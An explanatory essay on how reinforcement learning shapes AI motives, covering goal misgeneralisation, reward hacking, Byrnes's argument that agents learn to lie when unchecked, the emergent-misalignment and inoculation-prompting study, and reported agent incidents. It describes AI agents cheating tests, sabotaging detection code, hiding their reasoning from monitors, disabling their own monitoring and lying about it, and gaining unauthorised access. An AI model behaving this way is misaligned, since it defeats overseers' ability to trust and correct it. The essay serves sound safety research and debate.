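An agent can become very good at a task while learning the wrong goal. The standard demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents by RL on thousands of levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

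Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, but the agent learned a goal that only happened to coincide with it. In reward hacking, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

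Both failures were easy to see and fairly easy to fix. The dispute about motives mainly concerns agents capable enough to hide such failures.

### Lying and getting caught

In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that nearly all RL uses what he calls "behaviourist" reward functions, and that these will eventually produce agents that scheme. A reward function is behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The score in an Atari game is behaviourist, and so is the reward in RLHF, which depends on the text that a language model produces. A behaviourist reward function can punish a lie only if something visible gives the lie away, so designers who think they are punishing lying are in fact punishing getting caught.

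Suppose an agent can complete 60% of its jobs. It earns 1 if it reports success and nobody finds a problem, 0 if it admits failure, and −1 if a check shows that it lied. It can tell in advance which jobs somebody will check. Its average reward depends on when it lies.

| Policy | Checks on 75% of jobs | Checks on 99% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lies after every failure | 0.40 | 0.21 |
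| Lies after a failure only if nobody will check | 0.70 | 0.604 |

More checking reduces the reward for indiscriminate lying, but selective lying always gets slightly more reward than honesty. Byrnes argues that training sometimes reinforces "follow the rules", but always reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". He expects a capable agent to end up with the second motive. It would then scheme, acting cooperatively while looking for a chance to do something its designers would never allow, such as copying itself out of the laboratory and gathering money and computing power elsewhere.

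The table supports Byrnes on the direction of the incentive but not on its strength. With checks on 99% of jobs, selective lying gains only 0.004 per job, and that requires the agent to predict the checks perfectly. Whether training would find and strengthen such a small advantage depends on the learning process.

Byrnes makes the claim mainly about "brain-like" agents, which would learn and plan by a form of model-based RL that nobody has invented yet. He applies it to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from RL and not from pre-training, which he didn't think was true of the models of 2025. His essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) explains why the source of competence matters. An AI system can do impressive things by searching for actions that bring about a result, or by imitating people who can do them. A system that imitates people picks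 up some of their decency along with their skills, while one that searches for whatever works doesn't tend to.

In the same essay, Byrnes predicts that imitation alone will never take language models far beyond human knowledge. Since then, language models have helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and have solved other famous problems. Outsiders can't yet tell whether imitation goes further than Byrnes thought or RL now contributes enough for his warning to apply to language models too.

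### Traps, short tasks and better overseers

Designers could set traps by giving an agent fake opportunities to break the rules and punishing it whenever it took one. Byrnes recommends traps as a test but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. A prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and will walk out if the guards disappear and the gate is open. Similarly, an agent might only learn to recognise traps. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and it is disputed whether training would give an agent a comparable desire.

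Byrnes argues that training may not favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" just because the first seems simpler, since RL agents already learn rules with exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghosts have turned blue.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that rewards cover bounded periods. If a reward depends only on what an agent did in the last hour, secretly gathering power helps the agent only if it increases the reward within that hour. Byrnes answered that how far ahead people plan doesn't depend on how long they waited for past rewards. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a career plan covering the next 30 years. This is a reasonable answer for agents that plan as people do. For language models trained in closed environments, Byrnes accepts that short training tasks probably limit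 the damage, but he expects developers to give up that protection to get more capable models.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also proposed improving the reward model alongside the agent, so that the agent never gets far ahead of its overseer. Byrnes replied that the overseer would still make mistakes. Shah thought Byrnes was setting the standard too high, because the overseer only has to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit it. He also complained that Byrnes treats hostile AI systems as perfect and helpful ones as full of flaws.

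Byrnes rewrote this part of his argument in response, and now grants that AI assistants might stop an agent from sliding gradually from flattery into serious deception. He still thinks the agent would want to escape if it were certain of success. He compares it to a small child who loves climbing and would like to go to outer space. Adults can easily stop the child from going, but would find it very hard to stop the child from wanting to. Shah and Byrnes are therefore partly answering different questions, because good oversight could make an agent safe for as long as the oversight keeps up, whatever the agent wants.

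### Whether agents come to want reward

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. In the lever example, the update strengthened whatever had produced the press, whether or not the rat was thinking about reward. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. At those moments, the robot's computations mostly concern rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens those computations.

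The robot might later discover that the button changes how it behaves. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would make it care about buttons. People avoid highly addictive drugs for much the same reason. They know the drug would feel rewarding, but they don't want to become someone who lives for it. Turner also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but hardly anyone thinks of that as their main goal.

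A commenter replied that an agent that understands its situation well will usually score higher by doing whatever it expects will be rewarded than by just trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Turner had limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, and weakened it further in 2025 after acknowledging that it overlooked pre-training, which gives a language model the concept of reward before RL begins. RL could then strengthen the model's existing thoughts about reward.

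Turner's argument counts against the common assumption that a trained agent must care about its score above everything else. It doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, because an agent that never thinks about reward can still learn to lie when nobody will check.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a toy mathematical model to work out when RL should produce reward-seeking, where the agent habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In the model, each attempt at a task uses either this reasoning or ordinary skill at the task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually get perfect scores. The agent ends up reward-seeking if reasoning about reward starts out more successful and ordinary skill is slow to catch up, or if reasoning about reward improves much faster than ordinary skill.

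As a simplified example, suppose reward-seeking occurs in 1 attempt out of 1,000, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5 until ordinary skill catches up. If that takes ten rounds, reward-seeking will have reached only about 5% of attempts. If practice on other tasks doubles the effect, so that each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, it will have reached about 77% after ten rounds.

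Reasoning about the grader could be useful on any task that has one, while many skills help with only a few tasks. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This would be awkward for developers, because they vary training tasks to make models more generally capable, and varying the levels could have fixed the CoinRun agents. But the prediction depends on reward-seeking carrying over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. The essay's model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker, which the essay describes as probably unrealistic. The essay proposes experiments on small language models to test the idea.

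### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes wants designers to look for rewards that depend partly on what an agent is thinking, and he believes the human brain already has some. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns during a person's lifetime. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and supplies innate drives, such as the badness of pain and the goodness of eating when hungry. These drives work like the reward function in RL. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division as a guide for AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend.

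In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain thought-based reward. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but they can't directly build one that detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, people would soon learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore suggests that the brain's reward system has its own learner, which extends the bad feeling from seeing a spider to believing that one is nearby.

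*Social drives 1* proposes that social drives work in a similar way, and names four kinds of social reward, including "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward". A person enjoys a friend's approval, and gets a weaker version of the same reward by imagining it. Someone who could steal without risk may still feel bad about it because they imagine what their friends would think. A behaviourist reward function has no equivalent, since an undetected theft changes nothing it can measure.

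Byrnes admits that this effect can be very weak and that people find ways around it, for example by deciding that the victim doesn't matter. He also has no design for building such a drive into a machine. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he asks other researchers to look for one.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning in his reply to Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience", which proposes a second network to choose what to reward. He argues that all the rewards available to that network are behaviourist. For example, a powerful enough agent rewarded for a user's step count and heart rate could earn the most by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. If every reward the second network could choose is dangerous, choosing between them cleverly doesn't help. He also thinks designers can't rely on correcting mistakes as they appear, because a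 capable agent would expect the correction and plan around it. His examples make the risk clear, but they don't prove that every combination of measurements would have this result.

Thought-based rewards could fail in the same way as behaviourist ones. A commenter pointed out that an agent might learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity without being sincere, which would turn "don't get caught" into "don't let the detector notice". Byrnes partly agreed and added that some thought-based rewards, such as a reward for curiosity, would make an agent harder to control.

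An experiment at OpenAI suggests that this is a practical problem. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues used one language model to monitor another's written reasoning while it worked on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the reasoning, compared with 60% when it had access only to the actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With strong enough training, the model still cheated frequently but stopped writing down its intention to do so. This shows that training against a detector can make the detector less effective. It wasn't a full test of Byrnes's proposal, which concerns what happens inside the network, because written reasoning is a kind of output.

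### Means that become ends

Designers can also specify the wrong goal by misreading what people want. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables and eat them to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm an agent can do by mistaking a means for an end. If the coffee-making agent found grinding rewarding in itself, it might grind beans for ever and never make a cup.

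The example has three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state until it can move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the reward at the goal is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average, so that a full round takes 100 steps. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except at the intermediate state, where it is 2 instead of −1.

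| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Go on to the goal every time | (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 | (100 + 2)/100 = 1.02 |
| Stay at the intermediate step | −1 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay at the intermediate step, which is the worst thing it could do. Although the error was small compared with the value of the goal, the agent can collect a reward of 2 on every time step by staying, and can reach the goal only about once in a hundred time steps.

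A common way of learning rewards from human feedback can produce this error. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip containing more reward. In practice they also consider what is likely to happen after each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, and the data consist of enough comparisons between single moves from the same state, the method learns each state's value and treats it as the reward.

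Something like this happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In one game, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues proved their result about small errors only for the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends in less tidy ways. The two warning signs they identify are a goal the agent can reach only rarely and a step towards it that the agent can repeat indefinitely.

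To avoid the error, a designer has to work out how much of each choice reflects what a person enjoys and how much reflects what they expect to happen later. That requires at least a partial theory of how people choose.

### When cheating spreads

The most detailed evidence that reward can affect a model's motives more widely comes from "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL", which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They further trained a pre-trained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they trained it by RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. For example, a program could pass a test by ending early in a way the testing system counted as a success.

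The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, about half the time its reasoning included a plan to pretend to have good ones. Nobody had trained it to do either. After ordinary RLHF, it behaved well in conversations that resembled the training, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

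When the researchers told the model in its RL training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They call this method inoculation prompting. They explain the fall by saying that pre-training had linked cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission weakened the link.

The reward was the same under both prompts and the model cheated under both, but it learned to behave very differently in other situations depending on the prompt. This is strong evidence that rewarding behaviour doesn't determine a language model's motives. It is also partly encouraging, because the researchers greatly reduced the harm without making the reward more accurate. However, they had taught the model how to cheat in advance, so the study doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary training. *Conditional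 misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can make a model seem fixed when it still misbehaves more widely in response to particular cues in the context.

### Agents outside the laboratory

Agents have since misbehaved in real work. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". ABC News reported two more recent cases that month in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring". In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the agents might only have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

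Other companies have had similar problems. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious.

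The four cases show how hard it is to infer a motive from an action. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. A model that believed what it was told could have done harm without a bad motive, but one that noticed the mistake and carried on would be much more worrying. In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

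Companies catch some problems before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests" cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

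Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in detail that the risk of catastrophe from its models' motives was low. It claims, among other things, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

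Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Their reason for thinking the risk is low matters more than the conclusion itself, because limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives, while good motives might continue to protect them.

### Theory first, or training and testing

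Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build much more capable AI systems without a far better understanding of how they work. Developers train these systems by adjusting billions of numbers, but can't determine an agent's goals from those numbers or from the training. Evolution, for example, rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. That would have been hard to predict just from knowing what evolution had rewarded.

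Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers usually learn from failure, but they object that this method stops working once a system is powerful enough to prevent anyone from correcting it. However many weaker systems developers test, the first system that could take control will be in a situation that none of the others faced, and a mistake at that point could be final. They conclude that governments should halt the development of such systems.

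Anthropic's 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety" argued for working by experiment. It said that researchers need access to the most capable models because many safety problems may not appear in weaker ones, and because nobody can work out in advance which methods will succeed. Inoculation prompting supports this approach. The researchers had a rough idea of how language models generalise but no general theory of motives, and they measured a large effect from changing a few words. Years of theoretical work, much of it at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, have not produced a method that developers can use to give a large neural network a chosen goal.

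The two sides disagree most about whether evidence from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. If capabilities and motives change gradually, developers can use each generation to anticipate problems in the next. But if a model behaves well only because it can't yet get away with behaving badly, its good record will be misleading. No number of clean tests would settle this, because tests can't include a real opportunity to take control. Fast progress also leaves less time to learn from each generation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

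Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, gives developers evidence beyond behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, using interpretability, questioning and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. The same year, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. In their tests, it detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations.

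Interpretability can also help with models that behave well because they recognise a test. In 2025, when Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* still lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

These methods work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. Marks and colleagues had planted the hidden goal themselves, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues needed examples of honest and deceptive answers to train their probe. Researchers cannot collect such examples for a motive that nobody has thought of. A signal that a model represents deception also does not establish that the model is motivated to deceive, since novelists and fraud investigators have to think about lies too.

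Designers can give a language model many human-like motives without a full theory of the mind, because training on human text provides a starting point and feedback can adjust it. Checking those motives takes more theory than instilling them. To distinguish an honest agent from one waiting for an opportunity to deceive, researchers need an account of how the two differ internally, and they have to confirm it on agents whose motives are already known. So far, these are mostly agents in which researchers planted the motives themselves.
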